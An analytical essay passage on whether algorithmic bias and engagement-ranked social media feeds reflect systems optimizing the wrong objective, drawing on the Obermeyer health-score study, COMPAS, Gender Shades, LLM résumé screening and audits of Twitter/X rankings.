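Step 2 requires a value judgment that depends on the decision being made. When the playbook's team studied emergency room triage, they cared most about critical patients left waiting, since a quick look at someone who turns out to be fine does little harm. So they asked doctors and nurses to list the conditions they would not want to miss, then counted how many of these the existing triage rule caught. The rule did much better for White patients than for Black patients. In a program with few places, by contrast, giving a place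 to someone who doesn't need it keeps out someone who does.

### A health score that predicted cost

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) reported the best-known case. The researchers had access that outside researchers almost never get, to the scores, inputs and label of a commercial product used by hospitals across the United States. KFF Health News' *Racial Bias In Hospitals* (2019) names Optum as the maker. Hospitals used the score to choose patients for care management programs, which give people with complex illnesses more attention from nurses and extra primary care appointments. The hospital in the study automatically put forward patients who scored above the 97th percentile and prompted doctors to consider those above the 55th. The study covered 43,539 White and 6,079 Black patients from 2013 to 2015.

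The algorithm's training label was a patient's total medical costs in the coming year. Its predictions were used to decide who should get extra help, and the product's stated goal was to predict complex health needs.

The score looked fair when checked against cost, the label it was trained to predict. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. But Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8, a difference of 26.3%. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed worse health among Black patients, which strengthens the finding because a count of diagnoses depends on whether a doctor made them.

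Both results can hold because the health system spends less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. At the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year. Obermeyer and colleagues list possible reasons, such as poor transport, competing demands from work and child care, lower trust in medicine and differences in how doctors treat Black patients. Leaving race out of the program's inputs did not prevent the bias, because the disparity was already in the costs it was trained to predict.

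For step 4, the researchers trained three new programs on the hospital's data, changing only the label, and tested them on patients left out of the training data. The table describes the 3% of patients whom each program scored highest.

| Label | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all costs captured | Share of all active chronic conditions captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
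| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the label nearly doubled the share of Black patients. It also made predictions of cost less accurate, though not severely so.

Two other figures from the study are more widely cited, and neither comes from this experiment. One is that removing the bias would raise the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. Obermeyer and colleagues got that number from a simulation in which they replaced healthier White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The simulation used patients' actual health in the year being predicted, which no program has in advance. So 46.5% indicates the size of the problem rather than the effect of a new label.

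The other figure, an 84% fall in bias, comes from the manufacturer's data. After hearing about the results, the manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million commercially insured patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. A new label that combined predicted health with predicted cost reduced the excess to 7,758. That is a large improvement, even though the new label still included cost, but it measures excess illness at a given score and doesn't show how many more Black patients would get into a program.

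Doctors had a say in enrollment and could have corrected the score's errors, but they corrected very little. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled. Choosing patients at random within each band of scores would have produced 18.3%, and the difference could easily be chance. Choosing those with the worst predicted health within the same bands would have produced 26.9%. This makes it hard to blame the disparity on how people used an otherwise good score.

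The case therefore supports the first three premises of the bridging argument about as well as any real case could. The strongest reply is that the programs exist partly to save money, so a hospital that cared only about savings might have wanted a cost label. Obermeyer and colleagues grant that this choice of label was reasonable. But they also report that the programs mainly prevent emergencies, and increase spending on things like primary care. Even a hospital interested only in money would arguably have done better to predict avoidable costs, which raises the Black share from 14.1% to 21.0%. The score's objective was a poor fit for either purpose, but a much worse one for meeting need.

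### What has changed since 2019

Obermeyer and colleagues end their paper by describing their unpaid collaboration with the manufacturer and their hope of including the improvements in a later version of the algorithm. This plan isn't evidence that hospitals received a corrected product.

Spending also remains a common measure elsewhere in American health care. Managed Healthcare Executive (2025) reported that payments to Medicare Advantage plans, the private alternative to the public insurance program for older Americans, are still based on spending patterns that partly reflect poor access to care. A study it covered used claims from more than 4.3 million Medicare beneficiaries to test two remedies that keep spending as the basis. One makes the payment formula meet "fair spending" targets for certain racial and ethnic groups, and the other adjusts payments after the formula has run. The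 targets arguably still change the objective, because the formula now has to do more than match past spending.

*Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (2026) re-audits the care management case and supports the original finding. It fits two new models to the original study's inputs, one trained on costs and the other on the number of chronic conditions. Training on conditions instead of costs reduced the racial gap in prediction error by 0.47 conditions, which is substantial when the average patient had 1.35. But the cost model also overestimated women's conditions by 0.73 more than men's, an error that the conditions model did not show. An auditor who compared only racial groups would have missed it. The commercial score, once converted to a prediction of illness, had a much smaller sex gap of 0.11, so this result is mostly a reason for caution about cost labels in general.

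Chronic conditions aren't an ideal label either. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) points out that medical records understate illness among people who get substandard care or can't easily see a doctor. The playbook acknowledges that its own replacement labels are also imperfect and advises auditors to check several. If laboratory results, diagnoses and hospital stays all show the same gap, one faulty measure is less likely to have produced it.

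Sometimes the right label isn't in any dataset. A hospital may want to know how ill a patient will become without extra help, but the records of patients enrolled in a care program show only what happened with that help. Research summarized by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute calls the resulting error "target specification bias" and notes that people have to infer the missing outcomes from background knowledge. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) applies this distinction between intended and recorded outcomes to language models used for risk prediction. In its care management task, the intended target is what a patient's care would cost without enrollment. Only about 0.9% of those records involve enrollment, so the distortion is probably small on average. It could matter more in child welfare, where the intended target is the risk that a child will be reported again if the agency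 takes no action now.

### Predicting A while hoping for B

Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021), in *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B*, generalize from cases like the health score. They argue that mismeasured proxies are a distinct mechanism of bias and are harder to detect than others. A program that predicts the proxy very accurately will pass every test that uses the proxy as the standard. The title echoes Steven Kerr's 1975 management article on the folly of rewarding A while hoping for B, which is about employers who reward what they can easily count and then complain about what they get.

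The playbook gives more examples. Clinics want to know which patients will choose to skip an appointment, but their software predicts any missed appointment, including those missed for lack of a ride. Doctors want to know how bad a patient's knee arthritis is, but the standard grade records what radiologists see on an x-ray, and radiologists miss causes of knee pain that affect underserved groups. The reasoning predates machine learning. In 1977 the US Supreme Court ruled against a prison system that required job applicants to meet a minimum height and weight as a proxy for strength, which it could have tested directly.

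In Brookings' *To stop algorithmic bias, we first have to define it*, Obermeyer's team reports that biased proxies caused nearly all the bias they found in later work. They have looked at more live systems than most researchers, but organizations came to them for help, and people known for finding bad labels will tend to get cases with bad labels. That share may not hold for classifiers in general.

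Both the playbook and the Brookings article compare algorithms to a genie in a joke. A man wishes to be rich, and the genie replies, "OK, Rich, what's your next wish?" Alignment researchers tell similar stories about machines that follow instructions too literally. The comparison is fairly accurate for this class of bias, because the engineers asked for a prediction of cost and got one.

### Copying past decisions at Amazon

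In 2018 Reuters reported that Amazon had abandoned an experimental program that gave job applicants one to five stars. Engineers had trained it on résumés the company received over ten years, most of them from men. The program marked down résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. The engineers edited it to ignore those terms, but they couldn't be sure that it wouldn't find other ways to sort candidates by sex. Amazon said that its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates.

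This may be another bad label. The program learned which applicants resembled past ones, whereas the company presumably wanted to know who would do the job well. Step 4 is difficult here because a better label to retrain on is hard to find. Performance reviews are an obvious candidate, but Obermeyer and colleagues note that race and gender bias also affect supervisors' ratings. A company also has reviews only for people it hired, so the data leave out the women it wrongly turned away.

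A hiring record also differs from a hospital bill in that it records a decision the same company made for the same purpose, whereas nobody at the hospital thought a patient's bill was a decision about how ill the patient was. A program that reproduces the hiring record has therefore done what the company's own staff did. Calling the program misaligned is accurate if the standard is who would do the job well, but misleading if it suggests that the error began with the program.

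### Poor performance on darker-skinned women

In *Gender Shades*, also from 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that classify a person's gender from a photograph. They assembled 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries, so that the test would include enough people with darker skin. The worst program misclassified 34.7% of darker-skinned women, while no program misclassified more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men.

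Here the label matched the task the companies had set, with no stand-in for gender such as height or hair length. An ordinary accuracy check by group was enough to expose the failure. The playbook groups this work with pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen from light passing through the skin and performed worse on Black patients. In both cases the usual remedy is to keep the same target and get better data on the people the program serves badly. When Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini retested newer versions of the three programs, the error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points.

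Someone could still reasonably argue that this is misalignment. Engineers usually train a classifier to minimize its average error over the training examples. If only a few examples show darker-skinned women, mistakes about them barely change the average, so training does little to correct them. On this account the label was fine, but the objective was wrong because it gave some people almost no weight. An auditor could test this by retraining on the same photographs with every group weighted equally and seeing how much the gap shrinks, since whatever gap remains is due to a shortage of data.

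A more basic objection is that nobody should guess people's gender from their faces. That is a dispute over step 2, and changing the training data won't settle it.

### When the fairness criteria conflict

COMPAS is a program that scores defendants on their risk of reoffending, and US courts have used it in decisions such as whether to release someone before trial. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica compared its scores with later arrests in one Florida county. *Ethical trade-offs in AI for mental health* reports that Black defendants were twice as likely as White defendants to be falsely flagged as high risk, while White defendants were twice as likely as Black defendants to be falsely rated low risk. The company behind COMPAS replied that a high score meant roughly the same chance of reoffending for defendants of either race.

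Both claims were broadly right, and the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed in 2017 why they can be. For any group of people,

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The symbols have the following meanings:

- *p* is the base rate, or the share of the group who go on to reoffend.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people flagged as high risk who go on to reoffend.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of people who reoffend whom the program did not flag.
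- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of people who do not reoffend whom the program flagged anyway.

The identity follows from counting people. Suppose there are two groups of 1,000 defendants, each with a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.4. In the first group the base rate is 0.5, so 500 people reoffend and the program flags 60% of them, or 300. Since 60% of flags are correct, the program flagged 500 people in all, 200 of them wrongly. The other 500 people in the group did not reoffend, and the program flagged 200 of them, so the false positive rate is 40%.

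In the second group the base rate is 0.3. The program flags 300 people, including 180 of the 300 who reoffend and 120 of the 700 who do not, so the false positive rate is about 17%. A flag is equally reliable in both groups, and the program misses the same share of reoffenders in each. Yet a person who would not have reoffended is more than twice as likely to be wrongly flagged in the first group as in the second.

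No adjustment to the program can make all three rates equal while the base rates differ, unless the program makes no false flags. Suppose the court insists on a false positive rate of 40% in both groups and keeps the false negative rate at 40%. The program must then wrongly flag 280 people in the second group, and only 39% of its flags there will be correct. That harms 160 more people and helps nobody in the first group. Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023) argue in *Designing equitable algorithms* that popular fairness constraints often make things worse for people in marginalized groups and can leave every group worse off.

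COMPAS fits the wrong-objective account badly because people disagree about what its objective should have been, and even perfect labels would not resolve that conflict. ProPublica's standard was equal error rates, the company's was equally reliable scores, and a program that meets one will fail the other. In *Steps Towards Value-Aligned Systems*, Osoba, Boudreaux and Yeung (2020) treat algorithmic bias as a problem of value alignment, but they doubt the common assumption that a single controlling value exists and that researchers can discover it. If a legislature chose one of the standards, a program that violated it would be misaligned with the law. Until someone makes that choice, anyone who claims that COMPAS is misaligned needs to specify the standard, such as equal error rates.

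COMPAS also has a label problem. Its critics and defenders both checked it against arrests, because nobody has a record of who commits crimes. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* cites evidence that arrests differ systematically from offending. If police watch one neighborhood more closely, its residents will have a higher recorded base rate for the same behavior, and part of the difference in *p* will come from policing. A better label might therefore narrow the gap in false positive rates, though nobody knows by how much. Osoba and colleagues also describe simulations of a feedback loop, in which a seemingly fair program sends police to places where they have found crime before, they find more crime there, and the program uses the new records to send them back.

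A similar dispute can arise even when criteria don't conflict. *Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias* imagines a bank whose program approves fewer loans for an ethnic minority. The disparity disappears after controlling for income, assets, education and credit history, and the program predicts repayment accurately. But members of the minority have lower incomes and fewer assets because of discrimination in schools, housing and work. Some people will call the program unbiased because it is accurate, and others will call it biased because it makes an unjust inequality worse.

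Applying the four steps reveals no bad label in this case as long as the bank's purpose is to predict repayment. Someone who calls the program misaligned has to argue that the bank should have another purpose, such as reducing the wealth gap. *Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias* holds that calling an algorithm biased in public debate amounts to a moral demand, so the speaker owes a justification that nobody could reasonably reject. That standard is very demanding, and few people would accept it for all their other moral criticisms. But calling a program "misaligned" often amounts to a moral demand too, even though the word sounds like a measurement.

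### Systems that do not work at all

*The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022), by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and three co-authors, argues that many deployed AI systems do not work, and that scholars and policymakers skip the question of whether a system works when they ask whether it is ethical or value-aligned. Its catalog of failures includes tasks that no program could do, such as detecting criminality from a face, along with engineering mistakes, breakdowns after deployment and false claims by vendors. This is an objection to much of this discussion, because asking whether such a product has the right objective assumes that it is good at pursuing one.

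The objection has some force in the cases above. According to Reuters, Amazon's tool often recommended unqualified people and by the end returned results almost at random. In 2018 Julia Dressel and Hany Farid found that COMPAS was no more accurate than people recruited online who had little or no expertise in criminal justice. A simple formula using only a defendant's age and number of prior convictions did about as well. If a score adds so little, a court's best response may be to stop using it, and a long argument over its objective could delay that.

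The health score is harder to dismiss this way. The 3% of patients that the retrained cost program picked out accounted for 16.5% of all costs, so such a program can predict cost. Raji and her co-authors could reply that a product sold to find patients in need has failed at its job if it ranks sicker people below healthier ones. On that reading, "it doesn't work" and "it had the wrong objective" describe the same fault, and the second is more useful to the engineer who has to fix it.

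Before step 1, the incident coder should check whether the classifier predicts its own label noticeably better than a simple rule would. If it doesn't, the coder can record a product failure rather than a wrong objective. The coder could also wrongly blame the objective when a good classifier is used in a process that fails. Osoba and colleagues describe a child welfare agency that introduced a more accurate risk score, but its caseworkers then overrode the score more often than the evidence justified, a problem that a better label would not have fixed.

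### Language models that screen résumés

Language models complicate the procedure because they aren't trained for any particular decision. Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks studied their use in hiring in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025). They asked models such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, which newer versions have since replaced, whether to interview candidates whose résumés differed in the race or gender they implied.

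In simple tests, a short instruction to avoid discrimination removed the models' bias. It stopped working when Karvonen and Marks added realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12% between groups. Wherever significant gaps appeared, the models favored Black candidates over White ones and women over men, whereas Amazon's tool had favored men.

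For step 1, there is more than one training target. Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a large body of text, then train it further on signals such as which answers people prefer. Nobody labeled this data with who became a good employee. Step 2 is easy because the employer wants to know whom to interview. Step 3 is easier than it was for the hospital because the auditor can compare résumés that list the same qualifications. A consistent gap between them is enough to establish bias, so the auditor doesn't need to know how well anyone later did the job.

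Karvonen and Marks found the patterns in the models' internal activity that correspond to race and gender and neutralized them while the models were running. The gap usually fell below 1% and always stayed below 2.5%, and the models kept most of their ability. This is good evidence that the recommendations depended on race and gender, but it doesn't show which part of training produced that dependence. Step 4 also remains open, because Karvonen and Marks did not retrain the models on a better label.

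Given the direction of the bias, imitation of past hiring seems an unlikely explanation. A more plausible guess is that the later training rewarded answers that looked inclusive, and that this carried over into decisions where the employer wanted equal treatment. If so, the models had a wrong objective, much as the health score did. To find out, someone would have to repeat that stage of training with different ratings and compare the interview rates. For commercial models, only the companies that built them can do that.

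## Testing whether an engagement-ranked feed had the wrong objective

An auditor can test a classifier's label by retraining the classifier on a better one. The equivalent test for a feed is to rank the same posts by something closer to what people want and see whether the harm shrinks. This is harder because no company has a record of how much readers valued each post, whereas hospitals keep records of illness. Companies also control their own rankings, so for years outsiders could only guess what a different ranking would do. Researchers can now test one using browser extensions that reorder a feed on the user's own computer.

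### How a feed scores a post

About 42 million people use Twitter, now called X, every day. They write roughly 400 million posts, and each person reads only a few hundred, according to *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good*. Software on such a platform removes clearly illegal posts, selects candidate posts for each user, ranks them and inserts advertisements between them. The company wants to keep people entertained so that they see more advertisements, but that aim is too general to determine which post should come next, so the software ranks posts by predicted engagement.

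For each candidate, the software multiplies the predicted probability of each action, such as a like or a comment, by a weight and adds up the results:

score = (weight of a like × probability of a like) + (weight of a comment × probability of a comment) + …

Suppose post A is a neighbor's photograph of her garden, and post B accuses the school board of wasting money. The user is more likely to like A and more likely to comment on B.

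| Post | Probability of a like | Probability of a comment | Score with equal weights | Score if a comment counts 15 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.35 |
| B | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.53 |

With equal weights, A comes first. If a comment counts 15 times as much as a like, A scores 0.20 + 15 × 0.01 = 0.35 and B scores 0.08 + 15 × 0.03 = 0.53, so B comes first. B moves ahead of A once the comment weight passes 6. The predictions about the user are the same throughout and may be perfectly accurate.

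Weights on this scale are realistic. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) reports that X gives a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like, based on code that Twitter published in 2023. At that weight, B would lead 0.89 to 0.47.

Choosing the actions and their weights in a feed corresponds to label choice. Engineers can check a predicted probability against what users later did, but they have no such record to check how many likes a comment should count for. Premise 1 of the bridging argument, that the system optimizes a proxy, is plainly true of a feed like this. The dispute starts with premise 2, that the proxy departs from what people want.

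### An objective that leaves something out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use a feed to illustrate their result on incomplete objectives. Its designer cares about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and total utility is the sum of the four. Users' attention and screen space are limited, so the squares of the four amounts can't add up to more than 100. Well-being is extremely hard to measure and diversity is costly to measure, so the designer includes only ad revenue and engagement quality in the objective.

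Suppose the feed starts in chronological order, with diversity and well-being at 7 each and revenue and engagement quality at 1 each, for a total utility of 16. As the system raises revenue and engagement quality, diversity and well-being have to fall. Total utility rises at first, reaching 20 when all four are at 5. But nothing in the objective stops the system there. If no amount can fall below zero, the system continues until revenue and engagement quality are about 7.1 each and diversity and well-being are at zero. Total utility is then about 14.1, less than at the start.

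The reason generalizes. As long as an omitted good is above its lowest possible level, the system can give up some of it and use the freed attention to raise something in its objective. The proof that the loss has no limit, whichever goods the designer leaves out, rests on these assumptions:

- People value every good on the list, and more of any one uses up a shared resource.
- The set of possible states above any given level of utility is compact. Loosely, this means that a big enough change in any direction becomes either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns are the usual reason.
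- At least one omitted good can fall very far. In the example above, the floor of zero limits the damage.
- The system keeps going until the proxy is as high as it can get.
- Nobody changes the objective along the way.

The first two assumptions suit a feed fairly well, since a person who reads one post has less time for the next. The last two are doubtful, because no real feed extracts all the engagement it could, and companies change their ranking weights. In the model, regular changes guarantee improvement only if each new objective covers what people care about most at that moment and the system doesn't waste resources or change things faster than people can react.

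The theorem also does not determine how far along the curve a given feed is. In the example, total utility passes 18 once while rising and again while falling, under the same objective. The result therefore gives a reason to expect premise 2 to become true of a feed if its operator optimizes a fixed proxy hard enough, but only data can show whether it is true of a particular feed today.

### When clicks contradict considered wishes

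*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) gives a more specific reason to doubt engagement as an objective. It describes a party guest who absent-mindedly eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host could conclude that she loves chips and refill the bowl, when she was hoping somebody would take it away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would have been fine. The host means well in both cases but can see only how much she eats.

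The model splits the user into an impulsive part and a thoughtful part, and treats the thoughtful part's preferences as her real ones. Each item has probability *p* of appealing to the impulsive part, in which case she goes to the next item without deciding anything. Otherwise the thoughtful part decides whether to stay. Once the thoughtful part has nothing more to gain from the session, she leaves only at the first item that doesn't appeal to the impulsive part. On average, she goes through *p*/(1 − *p*) extra items before then.

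The table below puts illustrative numbers into the model. Each item is worth 2 to her until she has had enough and 0 afterward, and every item takes time that would have been worth 1 to her elsewhere.

| Feed | *p* | Items before she has had enough | Extra items | Session length | Net benefit to her |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.50 | 10 | 1 | 11 | 9 |
| More tempting | 0.90 | 10 | 9 | 19 | 1 |
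| More satisfying | 0.50 | 20 | 1 | 21 | 19 |
| Most tempting | 0.95 | 10 | 19 | 29 | −9 |

A company that tracks session length would see much longer sessions with both the more tempting feed and the more satisfying one, though the first wipes out most of a user's benefit and the second doubles it. With the most tempting feed, she can foresee that a visit will leave her worse off, so she stops opening the app. Engagement therefore climbs as the feed becomes more tempting, then collapses. Kleinberg and colleagues connect this pattern to the familiar case of a heavy user who suddenly announces that she is deleting her account.

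The model matters for premise 2 because the company in it wants only to make users happy. A charity that ran the same feed and read clicks the same way would make the same mistake, so the mistake doesn't depend on the pursuit of advertising money, which many complaints about feeds blame. The model doesn't show how much of people's time on a real feed goes to content they can't resist but don't value. Kleinberg and colleagues point to experiments in which people who stopped using social media appeared no less happy, and some appeared happier. Those experiments removed the whole app, so they can't separate the effect of the ranking from the effects of the app's other features.

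Users can train a feed by ignoring what they don't want, but in the model in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025), only those who plan far enough ahead find this worthwhile. A user in the model decides thoughtfully whether to open an item, but impulse determines how long she stays. If tempting items hold her for 10 minutes and rewarding ones for 4, she has to open fewer than 40% of the tempting items before the feed gets more of her time by showing rewarding ones. Each time she skips a tempting item, she gives up some pleasure now for a later benefit. Users who don't look far enough ahead keep opening the tempting items, so the feed keeps showing them.

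Shirali also finds that if users can send a small, deliberately tiresome signal, such as an extra click that gives them nothing, they don't have to plan nearly as far ahead. This is encouraging for "not interested" buttons, but they only help if people use them. A member of Netflix's recommendation team has said that only a small fraction of its users ever rate anything.

### The case for "recommender alignment"

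The phrase "recommender alignment" comes from researchers who think this kind of theory should guide how companies build feeds. In *What are you optimizing for?*, Stray, Vendrov and colleagues (2021) define the problem as aligning recommendations with the goals of users, system designers and society. They call clickbait one of the earliest recognized examples of misalignment in recommenders. Early systems showed people whatever they were most likely to click on, which rewarded striking headlines even when the content wasn't worth reading.

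Companies responded by changing the measure. Yahoo and Facebook began to use dwell time, the time a person spends on a page before returning to the feed. Facebook also compared how often people clicked on a post with how often they shared it. Later, Facebook and others paid people to label examples of clickbait and trained classifiers on the labels, which worked better than the simple measures. Stray, Vendrov and colleagues find the same pattern in other fixes, in which someone identifies a bad outcome and engineers build a way to detect it, then adjust the ranking to produce less of it.

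Clickbait is a small but good example of premises 1 to 3. The proxy was clicks, readers didn't want what it selected, and the remedy was a different proxy. Stray, Vendrov and colleagues warn, however, that moving from clicks to time spent may reduce clickbait but increase addiction, which is harder to measure. They also say that companies repair only the problems their designers notice, which favors the concerns of designers and their friends. They would rather ask users to review a summary of the past month's recommendations and say how well those recommendations matched their goals.

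Their definition also requires a feed to serve users, designers and society at once, which the news app couldn't do. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022), a later synthesis whose authors include employees of Meta, Google and Spotify, treats alignment as only one frame alongside fairness, well-being, human rights and "integrity", the industry's term for dealing with posts that break the rules. It doesn't try to reconcile these frames. It also notes that anyone who says a feed should not optimize for engagement still has to say what it should optimize for.

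A Netflix employee made that point more bluntly in a comment on *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area*, a forum post by Vendrov and Nixon, who also co-wrote the 2021 paper. They had argued to effective altruists, who try to work out where money and effort do the most good, that making recommenders fit user values was one of the best causes available. The employee, who had worked on a recommender, replied, "I genuinely don't know what this means." People would surely prefer Netflix's suggestions to random ones, the employee argued, so the system was already aligned in that basic sense, and nobody had said how to measure anything more demanding.

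The engineer gave the example of subscribers who say they want uplifting documentaries and then watch reality crime shows. If Netflix served them the documentaries and they canceled, it would be unclear which preference was the true one. And because Netflix earns money from subscriptions rather than viewing time, it can be misaligned with its customers only if their spending doesn't reflect what they want.

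The argument about spending applies much less to feeds funded by advertising. Even for Netflix, the chips model suggests that users cancel only after a long period in which its metrics looked excellent. The complaint about measurement is more serious, because no one has a scale for how aligned a feed is. Another commenter suggested a minimal standard, that a recommender is aligned if the user is better off because it exists. But someone can test premise 2 without an absolute scale by comparing two rankings of the same posts, just as the health score's researchers compared labels. The comparison needs a standard stated in advance, such as whether users say they want to see the posts at the top.

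### Whether feeds change people to make them predictable

In *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell made the stronger claim that feeds change what users want, rather than only serving fixed wishes well or badly. He argued that an algorithm built to maximize clicks will do better if it makes people's clicks easier to predict by changing the people, and that this is why feeds push people toward more extreme views. If he is right, feeds are much closer to what alignment researchers fear, because they would be changing the people they are supposed to serve. If he is wrong, premises 1 to 3 could still hold.

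The claim is true only if something in the system rewards future clicks and the posts change people in ways that make them more predictable. The scoring rule above doesn't reward future clicks, since it adds up what the user will probably do with this post now. A feed trained by reinforcement learning to maximize engagement over months would reward them. A company that tests many rankings and keeps whichever brings the most users back would also reward them, though less directly, even if each ranking is designed only to get the next click.

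Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, doubted the evidence for even the ordinary harms. Vendrov and Nixon had written that feeds were extremely addictive and that their side effects included damaged relationships, reduced cognitive capacity and political radicalization. Shah checked the four links they gave. Two were news articles, which he ignored on principle, and one was a study of what users believe about Facebook's algorithm. The fourth was about phones and cognitive capacity, and he asked why recommenders should be blamed when email could just as easily be the cause. He wrote that he wasn't convinced either way about whether recommenders were a major problem.

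Ignoring all news articles goes too far, since reporters sometimes obtain internal documents that researchers never see. But Shah was right that the four links came nowhere near showing that recommenders cause these harms. Vendrov agreed and said he had reached the same view over the past year. On October 18, 2021, Vendrov and Nixon added a note to the post saying that the evidence for concrete harms from recommenders "is quite weak and speculative" and that their main argument doesn't strongly depend on the paragraph in question. Their argument was that work on recommenders would also help align far more capable AI.

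Shah and Vendrov also disagreed about what these systems can do. Vendrov said that recommenders trained by reinforcement learning, a small but growing share at the time, could carry out complex new sequences of actions toward an objective. Shah asked how he knew, and thought that most such systems were better described as repeating what had worked before. Shah's view is a good reason to doubt that a feed plans ahead, but a weaker reason to dismiss Russell's argument, because a system that only repeats what worked could still change people if changing them was what had worked.

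### Asking users about the posts they were shown

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test of premise 2 on a real feed, reported in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users and collected two sets of tweets for each person: the top ten from Twitter's own ranking, which at about that time predicted ten kinds of engagement, and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw all the tweets in random order and said, for each one, whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

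Overall, people slightly preferred the tweets that Twitter's ranking had picked to those in the chronological feed, by 0.06 standard deviations (SD). A standard deviation is the typical spread of people's answers, and researchers usually call a difference of 0.2 SD small, so this one is tiny. For political tweets, however, people preferred those in the chronological feed, by 0.18 SD.

The ranking also favored hostility. The tweets it selected expressed more anger than the chronological ones (by 0.47 SD, or 0.75 SD among political tweets) and more animosity toward the other political side (0.24 SD), and they left readers feeling worse about that side (0.17 SD). The chronological tweets came from accounts each person had chosen to follow, so these differences aren't simply a result of whom people follow.

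This supports premise 2 on politics and comes close to refuting it on everything else, at least if the alternative is no ranking at all. Company tests had found that Twitter's ranking kept people on the site longer than a chronological feed did, yet users hardly valued its choices more. But a ranking built on what people say they want might do much better than either feed.

Milli and colleagues simulated a feed based on what users say they want by taking each person's roughly twenty tweets and keeping the ten that the person had rated highest. This feed was less angry, partisan and hostile than Twitter's, mostly because it dropped tweets from the other political side. Hostility toward the reader's own side fell, while hostility toward the other side stayed about the same. A version that broke ties in favor of less hostile tweets avoided most of this problem. Even so, following users' stated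 preferences can give them more of their own side's opinions, so it may serve users better without improving public debate.

The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and the audit covered a single point in time. The audit doesn't bear much on premise 3, since feeling worse about the other party just after reading a tweet may fade within hours.

In the fall of 2024, Epstein and colleagues asked 715 American users of X what they care about in life, using a standard list of 19 values such as tradition, caring and achievement. A language model labeled the values that posts expressed. The researchers then compared each person's ranking of the values with how often those values appeared in posts from accounts the person followed, and with how strongly X's algorithm promoted posts that expressed them. They measured each match as a correlation, where 1 means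 the same order and −1 means the reverse.

People followed accounts that roughly matched their values, with an average correlation of 0.30. The posts the algorithm selected from those accounts correlated slightly negatively with their values, at −0.15. The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a replication the figure for Republicans was slightly positive.

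The proposed explanation is how the feed weights each type of engagement. Likes and reposts matched people's values quite well (correlations of 0.22 to 0.41). Replies didn't, and for Democrats the correlation was slightly negative (−0.07), perhaps because people reply in order to argue. If X gives a predicted reply many times the weight of a predicted like, its feed could be ranking posts mostly by whether people will argue with them. The feed would then literally have the wrong objective, and an engineer could correct it by changing one number.

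The mechanism is still a hypothesis. The engagement data consist of 961 actions by 149 people, and Epstein and colleagues say the mechanism needs an experimental test. Values are also an indirect guide to what people want to read. A person can care about tradition and still enjoy posts about ambitious start-ups. The study adds support for premise 2, especially for Democrats on X, but less directly than asking people about the posts themselves would.

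### Changing the ranking and watching the users

Testing premise 3, that the departure causes the harm, requires an experiment that changes the ranking. Most such experiments measure affective polarization, which is how much more warmly people feel toward their own party than toward the other. They usually use a "feeling thermometer" from 0 to 100 degrees.

Andrew Guess and colleagues ran the largest of the four experiments below, with Meta's cooperation, during the 2020 US election. Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues published theirs in 2025. The other two appear in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) and *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026).

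| Experiment | Platform | Change to the feed | Participants and length | Effect on affective polarization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Facebook and Instagram | Newest posts first | More than 20,000 on each platform, three months | None detected |
| Piccardi and colleagues | X | Hostile political posts moved down or up | 1,256, ten days | About 2.1 degrees |
| Gauthier and colleagues | X | Ranking switched on or off | 4,965, about seven weeks | None detected |
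| Stray and colleagues | Facebook, X and Reddit | Constructive posts moved up or added | 9,386, six months | About 1.5 degrees lower |

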